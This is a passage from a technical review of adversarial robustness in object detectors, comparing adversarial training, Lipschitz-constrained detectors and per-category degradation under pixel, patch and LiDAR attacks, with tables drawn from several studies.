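Training on stronger attacks lowers a detector's score on clean images and flattens its curve. Training on EBAD at 10 levels barely lowered the clean score, but the detector scored only 39.3 at a test budget of 50. Training on EBAD at 50 levels lowered the clean score by about 7 points, and the score then hardly fell as the test budget grew. The detector trained on OSFD starts higher than the one trained on EBAD at 50 levels but falls faster, and linear interpolation between the tested points puts their crossing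 at a budget of about 20. The OSFD-trained detector would therefore score higher in a test at 10 levels but lower in a test at 30.

Each of those two training sets left the detector weak against the other attack. The detector trained on EBAD at 50 levels scored only 49.4 against OSFD, while the one trained on OSFD scored 69.1 there but did poorly against the strongest EBAD attack. The mixture in the last row scored 68.9 against OSFD and 64.8 against the strongest EBAD attack. Training on EBAD alone still did better in the last column, with 66.0, but the mixture had no comparable weakness. On Faster R-CNN, the same mixture scored 65.8 against OSFD perturbations computed on that detector, compared with 33.7 for training on EBAD alone.

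Mixing unaltered images into the training set worked less well than perturbing every image. When only a quarter of the images had CAA perturbations, YOLOv3's clean mAP was 2 points higher, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

The attacked scores are probably too high for a white-box test. Winter and colleagues don't state that they recomputed the test attacks on the retrained detectors, and some results suggest that they did not. The detector trained on EBAD at 50 levels scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked at 10 levels, although a damaging perturbation should have lowered the score. Retraining on clean images alone also raised the score at 10 levels from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the training images being more similar to the test images. The perturbations may also have become less effective because they were made for the detector's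 old parameters, much as TOG perturbations failed to transfer between two implementations of YOLOv3.

If the attacks were not regenerated for each retrained detector, these curves show how well each version resists attacks prepared for an earlier one. This is useful to know if an attacker has only an old copy of the model. A new attack on each retrained detector would probably lower all the curves and could also change the ranking of the training sets.

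In the first row of the table, the score without retraining levels off at around 18 to 22, even though the budget grows fivefold. OSFD reduced the same detector's score to 6.6 while changing no pixel value by more than about 7 levels. The levelling off must therefore come from the limits of EBAD, which concentrates on mislabelling, and not from any remaining robustness in YOLOv3.

### Limiting how far the output can move

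Adversarial training prepares a detector for particular attacks. LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues introduced in July 2026, instead limits how much any small change to the image can alter the network's output. A network g is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if, for every image x and every change δ:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of L, its output can move at most L times as far as its input. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each double a change could together enlarge it 1,024 times. If every layer has a constant of 1, the whole network's constant is at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. LipSSD keeps all the singular values of its convolutions close to 1, because layers that shrink signals too much are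 hard to train.

The limit on the Lipschitz constant doesn't cover the whole detector. The part that predicts box coordinates is unconstrained, and one pooling layer has a constant of 3. LipSSD therefore has no guarantee for AP, so its robustness has to be measured with attacks. The looser variant, SLipSSD, rescales the output of each convolution, which raises both the Lipschitz constant and the clean score.

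These are the mAP values at IoU 0.5 on KITTI, with L2 budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Clean | Localisation attack, ε = 1 | Localisation attack, ε = 3 | Vanishing attack, ε = 1 | Vanishing attack, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 27.5 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 63.8 | 34.4 | 76.3 | 43.2 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 70.4 | 48.9 | 75.9 | 64.9 |

SLipSSD's curve starts at almost the same height as SSD's and falls more slowly, so it is the clearest example here of a defence that changes only the slope. LipSSD's curve starts about 3 points lower than SSD's and falls even more slowly. Under the localisation attack, linear interpolation between the measured points gives a halving budget of about 0.8 for SSD and 2.6 for SLipSSD. LipSSD's halving budget is above 3.

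LipSSD overtakes SLipSSD, the other constrained detector, at a budget that depends on the attack. By the same straight-line estimates, this happens at about 0.3 under the localisation attack and just above 1 under the vanishing attack. At a budget of 3, LipSSD leads under all six attacks that Lébé and colleagues tried.

A single slope doesn't describe these curves well. Under the vanishing attack, SLipSSD loses only 3.7 points up to a budget of 1, then about 17 points per unit of budget up to 3. The constraint delays the loss more than it slows it. If Lébé and colleagues had tested only at a budget of 1, SLipSSD would have looked almost immune to this attack.

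How much the constraint lowers the score on clean images depends on the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, LipSSD scores 56.6 on clean images and the ordinary SSD scores 78.7, a gap of 22 points instead of 3. At an L2 budget of 3, LipSSD still scores higher under every attack, such as 37.4 versus 2.2 under the vanishing attack. The method also worked on another architecture, FCOS. It lowered the score on clean KITTI images by 4 points but raised the score under the classification attack at a budget of 1 from 35.1 to 69.0.

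Lébé and colleagues also compared the constraint with adversarial training on PASCAL VOC. Adversarial training flattened the curve much more, with a similar loss of clean performance. An SSD adversarially trained with Zhang and Wang's method scored 64.1 on clean images, and SLipSSD scored 65.1. Under the vanishing attack at an L2 budget of 5, the adversarially trained SSD still scored 33.1, while SLipSSD scored only 7.3.

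The effect of combining the two methods depended on the attack. The combined detector scored 61.2 on clean images, 2.9 points less than the adversarially trained SSD. Under the classification attack, which was part of its training, it scored 13.2 and the SSD scored 16.8. Both lost 47 to 48 points from their clean scores, so the constraint lowered the curve without making it flatter. Under the mislabelling attack, which was not used to train either detector, the combined detector lost 7.5 points and the SSD lost 25.7, so the constraint made the curve much flatter.

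## Which object categories fail first?

A per-category degradation curve plots the AP of one category against attack strength. An mAP curve averages these curves, so it can hide large differences between them. Take an invented detector with only two categories:

| Budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP for people | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| AP for stop signs | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
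| mAP | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Stop signs are easier to detect than people on clean images, but they fail first under attack. Their halving budget is about 1.2, compared with 3.2 for people and 1.75 for mAP. If both categories followed the bottom row in a second detector, its mAP curve would be the same, but under attack it would detect stop signs better and people worse than the first.

The more categories there are, the less each one affects the average. If a detector scores 80 AP on buses and an attack makes it miss every bus, mAP over the 20 PASCAL VOC categories falls by only 4 points.

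The AP of a single category is also an average over all the objects in that category. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that mAP can stay high even when a self-driving car's detector misses the one pedestrian who matters most. The paper therefore counts an image as unsafe if the detector misses any pedestrian completely. If an attack hides one of the ten pedestrians in each of ten images, recall falls only to 90%, but all ten images count as unsafe.

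### One attack for everything, or one per category

An evaluator can attack all the objects in an image together and report AP by category. This takes no extra computation, because mAP already requires the AP of each category. But the objects share one perturbation, so a category may keep a high AP only because the attack concentrated on others.

Computing a separate attack for each category avoids this problem and shows how well the category withstands an attack aimed at it. It also takes much more computation, since the evaluator has to attack each image once for every category it contains.

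### Five kinds of road object

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed a separate attack on a Faster R-CNN detector for each of five COCO categories: person, car, truck, traffic light and stop sign. Each attack was a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The algorithm goes through up to 500 images and adjusts the pattern at each one to lower the detector's confidence in objects of the chosen category. Teli and Oh chose 250 epochs, or passes through the images, and a maximum change of 10 to any pixel value.

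They kept only images in which the detector had found at least one object of the category before the attack, so that its ordinary failures would not count as attack successes. They then measured the share of images in which the detector still found something with confidence above 0.7, and the average number of such detections per image. Neither score accounts for whether the boxes match the labeled objects, so a confident false box counts as a detection.

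The table ranks the categories from most to least resilient:

| Rank | Growing perturbation, both scores | More epochs, by images | More epochs, by detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Car | Stop sign | Car |
| 3 | Traffic light | Car | Traffic light |
| 4 | Truck | Traffic light | Stop sign |
| 5 | Stop sign | Truck | Truck |

Person is the most resilient category in every column. Stop signs were the least resilient when Teli and Oh increased the size of the perturbation, but the second most resilient by images when they increased the number of epochs. One possible reason is that a pattern that hides stop signs takes many epochs to find but doesn't have to be large. Teli and Oh consider the size of the perturbation more important because it determines how visible the attack is.

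The result for people is the clearest. One pattern, at a size that Teli and Oh describe as imperceptible, made the detector miss each of the other categories in most images, but not people. AFOG, an attack designed for detection transformers, also had trouble hiding people in two of five example pictures, although it disrupted other categories, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

To get more correct detections to attack, Teli and Oh took their images from COCO's training set, which the detector was trained on. Detectors tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so all five categories may be less resilient on new images, and not necessarily by the same amount. The ranking also leaves out the size of the gaps between categories, and it comes from a single detector.

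### Balancing the categories during training

When one perturbation attacks every object in an image, a common category can dominate the loss. If an image contains nine chairs and one sofa, an ordinary detection loss gives the sofa roughly a tenth of the weight. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, average the loss within each category first, and then over the categories in the image:

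L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_j (classification loss of j + localisation loss of j)

C is the number of categories in the image, and n_c is the number of candidate boxes j that match objects of category c. The sofa now has half the weight. Chen and colleagues also cap each object's losses, because one very large loss could dominate the total too.

They used this loss both to attack SSD detectors and to train them. For comparison, they trained another detector with "object-wise" training, which caps the losses but doesn't balance the categories. They then published the AP of every PASCAL VOC category under three attacks, all with 10 steps and a budget of 8. These are some of the results under their version of Zhang and Wang's attack:

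| Category | Undefended | Object-wise training | Class-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2.0 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| Aeroplane | 1.0 | 38.3 | 35.4 |
| Person | 3.5 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| Train | 1.8 | 31.5 | 25.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Potted plant | 0.7 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Cow | 0.0 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| All 20 (mAP) | 1.1 | 22.5 | 22.0 |

Class-wise training improved every category compared with the undefended detector, but cars gained 39 points and cows about 9. Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as even, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

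Balancing the categories had a much smaller effect than adversarial training itself. Compared with object-wise training, class-wise training raised AP in 8 categories, including cow, dog and sheep, and lowered it in 11, including aeroplane and train. The gap between the strongest and weakest categories narrowed slightly. These changes depended on the attack. Under the class-wise attack, AP for cows was lower with class-wise training (3.3) than with object-wise training (5.8).

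Chen and colleagues note that most PASCAL VOC images contain few categories, which leaves class-wise training little to balance. COCO images contain more, and on that dataset class-wise training reached 14.2 mAP under an attack on the classification loss, compared with 10.0 for object-wise training. They don't break the COCO result down by category, so it is unclear which categories improved.

The table can't show which categories lost the most, because Chen and colleagues don't report clean AP by category. Cows may score 8.9 because the attack works well on them or because adversarial training had already made the detector worse at finding them. The undefended detector doesn't help here, since nearly all its scores are close to zero.

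Chen and colleagues also say that attacks mostly fail on categories that appear as large objects, such as bicycles and cars, and suggest that SSD's limitations with large objects may be the cause. They don't support this with measurements of object size. On the undefended detector, the highest scores for these two categories are both 9.2, which is close to 1/11 (about 9.1%), the AP that an 11-point average can give for a single correct box at the top of the ranking. These scores may therefore be an artefact of the metric.

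### Patches and conflicting rankings

Some of the best data by category come from studies of adversarial patches. A patch replaces a small area of the image with a pattern of any colours, so its strength depends on its size rather than on ε. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a patch in the top-left corner of each image, where it covered less than 6% of the image and didn't touch any object of the target category. The patch worked because detectors use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

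For each PASCAL VOC category, Saha and colleagues computed one patch to hide that category from a YOLOv2 detector. They computed the patch on half of the images and tested it on the other half. They ignored false boxes on the patch, so that a lower AP would mainly reflect missed objects. mAP fell from 76.9 to 56.2, which is far enough above zero for differences between categories to show.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPatch*, tested a different kind of patch on a Faster R-CNN. They trained a patch of 20 × 20 pixels to make the detector report a bicycle at the patch and ignore everything else. This lowered mAP from 75.1 to 25.1. The relative drops, calculated from the published AP values, differ greatly between the two studies:

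| Category | Saha and colleagues: one patch per category, YOLOv2 | Liu and colleagues: bicycle patch, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 63% | 66% |
| Train | 52% | 46% |
| Bird | 49% | 58% |
| Car | 24% | 65% |
| Person | 14% | 71% |
| Bottle | 10% | 86% |
| Sofa | 6% | 51% |
| Dining table | 0% | 69% |
| All 20 (mAP) | 27% | 67% |

A ranking of categories from one attack on one detector may not apply to another. Trains had the second-largest drop of the 20 categories in Saha and colleagues' test but the smallest in Liu and colleagues'. Bottles were among the four most robust categories in Saha and colleagues' test but had the second-largest drop in Liu and colleagues', after bicycles, whose AP fell to nearly zero. The studies differ in the detector, the aim of the patch and the treatment of false boxes, so the comparison can't show which difference reversed the order.

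Part of the ranking is more stable within Saha and colleagues' setup. When they computed a separate patch for each image, aeroplanes, trains, birds and boats again had the four largest relative drops. However, the individual patches left aeroplanes with an AP of 40.9, while the shared patch left them with 29.7. Individual patches should do at least as much damage, because an attacker who can choose a patch for each image could reuse the shared one. The test images were not exactly the same, but the size of the gap suggests that the search for individual patches often stopped too early. A category can therefore look robust because the attack on it was incomplete.

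A defence can also change which categories are weakest. Saha and colleagues trained a detector to rely less on the image outside an object's box. Under attack, its AP for aeroplanes was 50.9, about 21 points higher than the ordinary detector's, but its AP for people was only about 2 points higher. Aeroplanes had clearly been the most fragile category, but with the defence their relative drop was about the same as that for birds. Scores for the rarer categories are imprecise, because the test set had only 36 images for sheep, compared with 643 for people.

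Unusually, Liu and colleagues report AP by category for several patch sizes. They trained patches of 20 × 20, 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 pixels to look like cows to the detector. Even the smallest patch lowered mAP to 0.38 out of 100, and the largest lowered it to 0.29. They conclude that the smallest effective size differs between categories, citing motorbikes and potted plants among those that even the largest patch couldn't fully suppress. But AP for these two was only 0.43 and 0.33, so the detector had failed on them too. Showing which categories fail first would have required smaller or weaker patches.

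In *Category-wise Attack*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked CenterNet, which detects objects by locating their key points, and AP dropped by roughly the same percentage in every PASCAL VOC category. The same floor effect probably explains this result, because the attacks removed between 86% and 94% of mAP and left little room for the categories to differ.

### Pedestrians and cars in LiDAR data

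Some self-driving cars use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Their detectors take in a 3D point cloud and output 3D boxes. Attacks move, add or remove points, so their strengths aren't comparable to a pixel budget. Studies of these attacks can show whether categories differ in robustness, but the category rankings may not apply to detectors that work on photographs.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, tested six LiDAR detectors on KITTI with five levels of perturbation. Each level altered a quarter or half of an object's points:

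1. Move random points in random directions.
2. Move random points towards the object's centre.
3. Move the outermost points towards the centre.
4. Add or remove points at random.
5. Add or remove points at the object's edges.

From level 1 to level 3, the share of previously detected objects that the detector lost rose faster for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. Cars did better even though KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for them and only 0.5 for the other two categories.

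These results resemble per-category degradation curves, but the levels are different kinds of change rather than increasing amounts of one kind. When Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari altered a quarter of the points, three of the detectors scored better at level 5 than at level 4. The perturbations also rely on a rule of thumb about which points matter rather than a search for the most damaging change, so an optimised attack could give a different ranking.

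Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did use optimised attacks. They compared cars with a "safety-critical" group made up of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. These are the relative drops in AP on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, for two of the five attacks:

| Detector | Moving points: cars | Moving points: safety-critical | Adding points: cars | Adding points: safety-critical |
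|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5% | 85.8% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9% | 81.5% | 7.8% | 31.8% |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2% | 38.9% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| PointPillars | 10.0% | 23.9% | 85.4% | 36.5% |

Across four detectors and five attacks on nuScenes, the safety-critical group had the larger relative drop in 18 of 20 comparisons. In four of those 18, the attack hardly affected either group. Both exceptions involve PointPillars, under one attack that added points and another that removed them.

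Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that safety-critical categories are especially vulnerable, but their results on the Waymo driving dataset don't consistently support this. Moving points lowered AP for cars by 91.0% on CenterPoint and 88.5% on FocalFormer3D, while the safety-critical group lost only 61.1% on one of these two detectors. The conclusion holds for most of the nuScenes tests but not for LiDAR detection in general. The study also groups pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together, so it can't show which of them fails first.

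### How the studies compare

| Study | Detector and data | Strengths tested by category | Most robust | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teli and Oh | Faster R-CNN, COCO | A range of perturbation sizes | Person, car | Stop sign, truck |
| Chen and colleagues | SSD with class-wise training, PASCAL VOC | One budget | Car, aeroplane (by attacked AP) | Cow, potted plant (by attacked AP) |
| Saha and colleagues | YOLOv2, PASCAL VOC | One patch size | Dining table, sofa | Aeroplane, train |
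| Liu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | Three patch sizes, all near zero AP; one weaker patch | Train, sofa (weaker patch) | Bicycle, bottle (weaker patch) |
| Liao and colleagues | CenterNet, PASCAL VOC | One setting per attack | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari | Six LiDAR detectors, KITTI | Five levels | Car | Pedestrian |
| Chandorkar and colleagues | Four LiDAR detectors, nuScenes and Waymo | One setting per attack | Car on nuScenes, mixed on Waymo | Safety-critical group on nuScenes, mixed on Waymo |

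The studies disagree on whether people or cars are more robust. People did better in Teli and Oh's tests and in those of Saha and colleagues, who also found a smaller relative drop for people than for cars on KITTI photographs (34% versus 46%). Cars did better under Liu and colleagues' bicycle patch and in most of the LiDAR tests, and had higher AP under attack in Chen and colleagues' table.

Only Teli and Oh varied the size of one kind of perturbation for each category over a useful range, and they counted detections instead of computing AP. None of the seven studies reports AP by category at several pixel budgets, with clean AP for comparison and scores well above zero. The evidence on which categories fail first therefore comes mostly from tests at a single attack strength.

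Researchers could fill much of this gap without running new attacks, because anyone who computes mAP at several budgets already has the AP of each category and only needs to publish it. Görnhardt and colleagues, for example, tested seven attack strengths on driving scenes but report the share of AP that remained for the detector as a whole. Lébé and colleagues plot a curve for budgets from 0 to 1 on LARD, where the runway is the only category. Their KITTI tests include several categories, but at only two budgets above zero.

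## Why do some categories look more fragile, and when is the difference an artefact?

One category may lose more AP than another because its objects are easier to attack, or because the measurement treats the two categories differently. Small objects, few training examples, low confidence before the attack and a close resemblance to other categories could each make a category easier to attack. The evidence on these causes is indirect, because much of it comes from image classifiers and from detectors tested under ordinary noise.

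### Object size

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested how six families of open-vocabulary detectors respond to noise that no attacker has optimised. These detectors take the names of the objects to look for as text. To compare severities, the paper mainly used pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again. At severity s, each side shrinks by a factor of 2^s. The paper defined robustness as the share of the clean score that remains, or one minus the relative drop.

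Pathak and colleagues compared categories using one detector, GLIP-T, at severity 3. Robustness correlated with a category's average object size at 0.52 on COCO and 0.45 on ODinW-13, a set of 13 small datasets. Parking meters, stop signs and toilets were among the most robust COCO categories. Detectors were also more robust on images with one or two objects than on those with more than three, and their robustness levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects made almost no difference. They therefore suggest that some categories may do well because their objects tend to appear alone, and not only because those objects are large.

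If 0.52 is a Pearson correlation, like others in the study, size accounts for about 27% of the variation between COCO categories. Pixelation, however, makes some effect of size almost inevitable. At severity 3, an object 32 pixels wide keeps only 4 pixels of detail across, while one 96 pixels wide keeps 12. But under an L∞ attack, a large object gives the detector more to see and the attacker more pixels to change. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the damage grows with the number of inputs.

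The results under attack are mixed. Chen and colleagues thought that attacks mostly fail on large objects, but they didn't measure size. In Saha and colleagues' patch test, aeroplanes and trains, which often fill much of a photograph, had the largest relative drops, and bottles had one of the smallest. Stop signs were among the most robust categories under pixelation but the least resilient of five when Teli and Oh increased the size of their adversarial perturbation. The ranking of categories under ordinary noise is therefore a poor guide to their ranking under attack.

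A direct test is to compute AP separately for small, medium and large objects within each category. If stop signs and people of the same size lose AP at the same rate, size explains the difference between the two categories.

### Number of training examples

Teli and Oh list the number of COCO training samples for each category, which allows a quick check of whether common categories are more resilient:

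| Category | Training samples | Rank by samples | Resilience rank as the perturbation grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 64,115 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 12,251 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck | 6,127 | 3 | 4 |
| Traffic light | 4,139 | 4 | 3 |
| Stop sign | 1,734 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n items through the difference d between each item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

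Only trucks and traffic lights change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Frequency could therefore explain the ranking, but five categories are weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time. The result also depends on which of Teli and Oh's rankings one uses. When they increased the number of epochs instead of the perturbation size, the correlation with the sample counts was 0.7 for the ranking by detections and 0.3 for the ranking by images.

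Pathak and colleagues found almost no correlation between a category's robustness and its frequency, about 0.02 on both COCO and ODinW-13. This doesn't rule out an effect of frequency, because GLIP's developers trained it on other collections, where a category that is rare in COCO may have been common. They also plotted only COCO categories with more than 100 objects, which leaves out the rarest ones.

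Classifiers provide better evidence that class frequency doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, yet *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained classifier recognised 71.9% of ships but only 21.2% of cats under 20-step PGD.

How often each category appears in the training data could still contribute to the differences in robustness between categories. Researchers could test this by retraining a detector on equal numbers of objects per category and checking whether the robustness ranking changes.

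### Starting confidence

A detector that is barely confident about an object should lose it sooner. The closest test of this idea is a September 2026 study of a single category. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, asked whether one can predict how hard it will be to make a person vanish before running the attack. They estimate how far the image must move, in the L2 norm, before the detector's confidence in a person falls to its threshold:

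g = ln s − ln τ

distance ≈ 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

Here s is the detector's confidence in the person and τ is the threshold, so g is the margin the attacker has to remove. The slope b is the rate at which the margin initially falls in the steepest direction, and κ describes how that slope changes along the way. If the slope is constant, κ is zero and the distance is g/b.

How easily an attack removes a detection depends on both the detection's confidence and how quickly the attack can reduce it. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the detector finds two people, with confidences of 0.5 and 0.9. Their margins are 0.69 and 1.28. If the slope is 2 for both, the distances are about 0.35 and 0.64, so the less confident detection is easier to remove. But if the slope for the more confident detection is 4, its distance drops to 0.32 and it becomes the easier one to remove.

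Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on a YOLOv8s detector with two datasets: BDD100K and EventPed, a harder collection of pedestrian images. They ran PGD and the vanishing version of TOG with an L2 budget of 2.0 and up to 500 steps, then recorded the step at which the detector first missed at least one person. For each image, they used the smallest estimated distance among the people in it. These are the Spearman correlations between that distance and the number of steps:

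| Attack | BDD100K | EventPed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.975 | 0.922 |
| TOG | 0.607 | 0.701 |

The PGD result is impressive but not very surprising, because the formula estimates a distance in the steepest direction and PGD takes small steps in roughly that direction. If each step has an L2 length of 0.005, the step size in the study, a distance of 0.5 takes at least 100 steps. TOG has a different objective, so it is a more independent test. On BDD100K, its agreement with the estimate fell from 0.74 in images with one person to 0.50 in images with three.

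Images that were difficult for one attack were often difficult for the other. Of the hardest fifth for PGD, 71% on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed were also in the hardest fifth for TOG, compared with 20% expected by chance. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the image and the detector rather than the specific attack.

It is unclear how much of this comes from confidence, because Xu and colleagues report results for the full formula but not for the margin g alone. Extending the method to other categories would take little computation, since each object needs only one gradient and one further derivative calculation for the curvature. Comparing typical values of g and b for people and stop signs would show whether the two categories differ in confidence, in how quickly an attacker can reduce it, or in neither.

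### Similarity to other categories

The evidence that categories are more fragile when they resemble others comes mainly from classifiers. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8 levels. Differences between classes were negligible after ordinary training but severe after adversarial training. Adversarial training raised clean error much more for dogs and cats than for cars and ships, and it reduced their error under attack by less. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes across datasets, architectures and training settings, and attributed them partly to some classes having similar features.

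Zhi and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier under attack most often confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. In the internal features of an ordinarily trained classifier, cats lay closer to dogs, birds and deer than to cars and trucks. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has to shift an image's features less when a similar class is nearby.

*DAFA* (2024) builds a training method on the same idea. It argues that a weak class benefits more from moving its decision boundary with neighbouring classes than from moving its boundary with distant ones.

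The pattern is remarkably consistent across models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, evaluated 17 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and 5 for ImageNet without running any attacks. For an image x with the correct class y, their score is:

g(x) = √(π/2) × max(p_y − highest p of any other class, 0)

The values p are the classifier's outputs for each class, scaled between 0 and 1. Under the method's assumptions, g(x) is a lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to change the prediction. A class's score is the average of g(x) over its images. Cats scored lowest in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, while cars scored highest in ten.

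Shah and colleagues conclude that the data, not the training method, probably determine which classes are vulnerable. However, their score can't separate similarity between classes from starting confidence, because it measures the lead of the correct class on unattacked images, and a similar class reduces that lead.

Some detector results fit the same pattern. Under attack, Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained SSD detectors had much lower AP for cows and dogs than for cars and aeroplanes. But similarity should matter most when an attack makes the detector assign the wrong class to an object. A vanishing attack succeeds when the detector treats the object as background, so a dog's resemblance to a cat may be irrelevant.

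Pathak and colleagues roughly tested the effect of category similarity under noise by replacing the names of related categories with one broader name. Robustness under pixelation changed by about 0.14 on average, which they consider small, but in datasets with only one category the change only reworded the prompt. For attacks, an evaluator could adapt Winter and colleagues' AP-loc, which merges all categories, by merging only the animal categories. If this restores most of the lost AP, the detector still finds the animals but confuses their names.

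### How training changes the gap

Adversarial training can widen the differences between classes as its budget grows. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with budgets from 4 to 16 levels. These are accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-50 under FGSM with a test budget of 16. The last column is the square root of the variance they report:

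| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten | Standard deviation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15.4 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 19.7 |

Ships gained 28 points from the larger training budget and the average improved, but cats and deer, two of the weakest classes, each lost about 4 points.

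Ma and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier and two classes. In the simplest version, both classes have the same spread, and their error rates under attack are:

Φ(−a − b) for the stronger class and Φ(−a + b) for the weaker one, with b = k / (S − 2ε_train)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S is the distance between the class averages in each input value, and k is a positive constant. The training budget affects only b. If S is 40 levels, raising the budget from 4 to 16 shrinks the denominator from 32 to 8 and quadruples b, which lowers one class's error and raises the other's.

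The results under PGD are harder to interpret because of a floor effect. With 20 steps and the same test budget, average accuracy was 23.9% for the largest training budget but only 3.3% for the smallest, which left the classes little room to differ. From the smallest to the largest training budget, the standard deviation between classes rose from about 2.6 to 12.4 points but fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 as a fraction of average accuracy. The absolute losses for cats and deer under FGSM are better evidence that training can favour some classes at the expense of others.

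Newer training methods show that part of the weakness is avoidable. Zhi and colleagues choose the class weights that give the highest average loss, within a limit η on how unequal the weights may be. This is equivalent to minimising:

mean class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

With losses of 1, 2 and 3 for three classes and η = 0.5, the weights are about 0.04, 0.33 and 0.62, so training concentrates on the weakest class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for the worst class under AutoAttack rose from 18.8% with standard adversarial training to 32.3%. Average accuracy under attack fell only slightly, from 47.0% to 46.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.6%.

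In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Each class's errors add up to its error rate, so the worst class has the largest total. They penalise the matrix's largest singular value, which limits that total up to a constant factor. Two more epochs of training with this penalty raised one CIFAR-10 model's worst-class accuracy from 23.2% to 36.3% and its average accuracy from 52.5% to 53.5%. On a stronger starting model, worst-class accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.0%, but average accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.7%.

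Changing the training objective helps the weakest class more than it should if similarity alone determined a class's robustness. But that class is still well below the average, so similarity may well set a limit that reweighting can't remove.

### Absolute and relative drops

The choice of measure can change which category looks more fragile. If an attack lowers one category's AP from 0.60 to 0.30 and another's from 0.30 to 0.12, the first loses more AP (0.30 against 0.18) but a smaller share of its original AP (50% against 60%). Which category is more fragile depends on whether fragility is defined as absolute or relative loss.

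Shah and colleagues' results contain the same problem. They conclude that more robust classifiers treat classes less equally, because the gap between the strongest and weakest class grows with the average score. They also report a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality relative to the average, which points the other way. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the Spearman correlation with the average score, calculated from their published results, is about 0.90 for the gap and −0.81 for the Gini coefficient. Two of the models show why:

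| Model | Average score | Strongest class | Weakest class | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.258 | 0.024 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.654 | 0.335 | 0.319 | 0.105 |

The second model has the larger gap, but its strongest class scores only twice as high as its weakest, compared with more than ten times as high in the first model.

Relative measures can also mislead when the clean score is low. In Pathak and colleagues' study, a detector that its developers had fine-tuned for a different task kept 70% of its mAP under pixelation, while the original version kept 62%. But the fine-tuned version's mAP fell from 15.5 to 10.9 and the original's from 49.5 to 30.8, so the original scored far higher with and without pixelation.

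Evaluations should report clean and attacked AP for every category, along with the absolute and relative drops. An evaluator can then call one category more fragile than another without qualification if it loses more by both measures. If the two measures rank the categories differently, the claim should name the measure used.

### Categories with few objects

Rare categories have noisy AP, which makes them more likely to appear at either end of a ranking. If 80 equally robust categories have 20 test objects each, and the detector has an independent 50% chance of finding each object under attack, there is about an 80% chance that it finds a quarter or fewer of the objects in at least one category. Someone who looked only at the lowest score would wrongly conclude that this category was unusually fragile.

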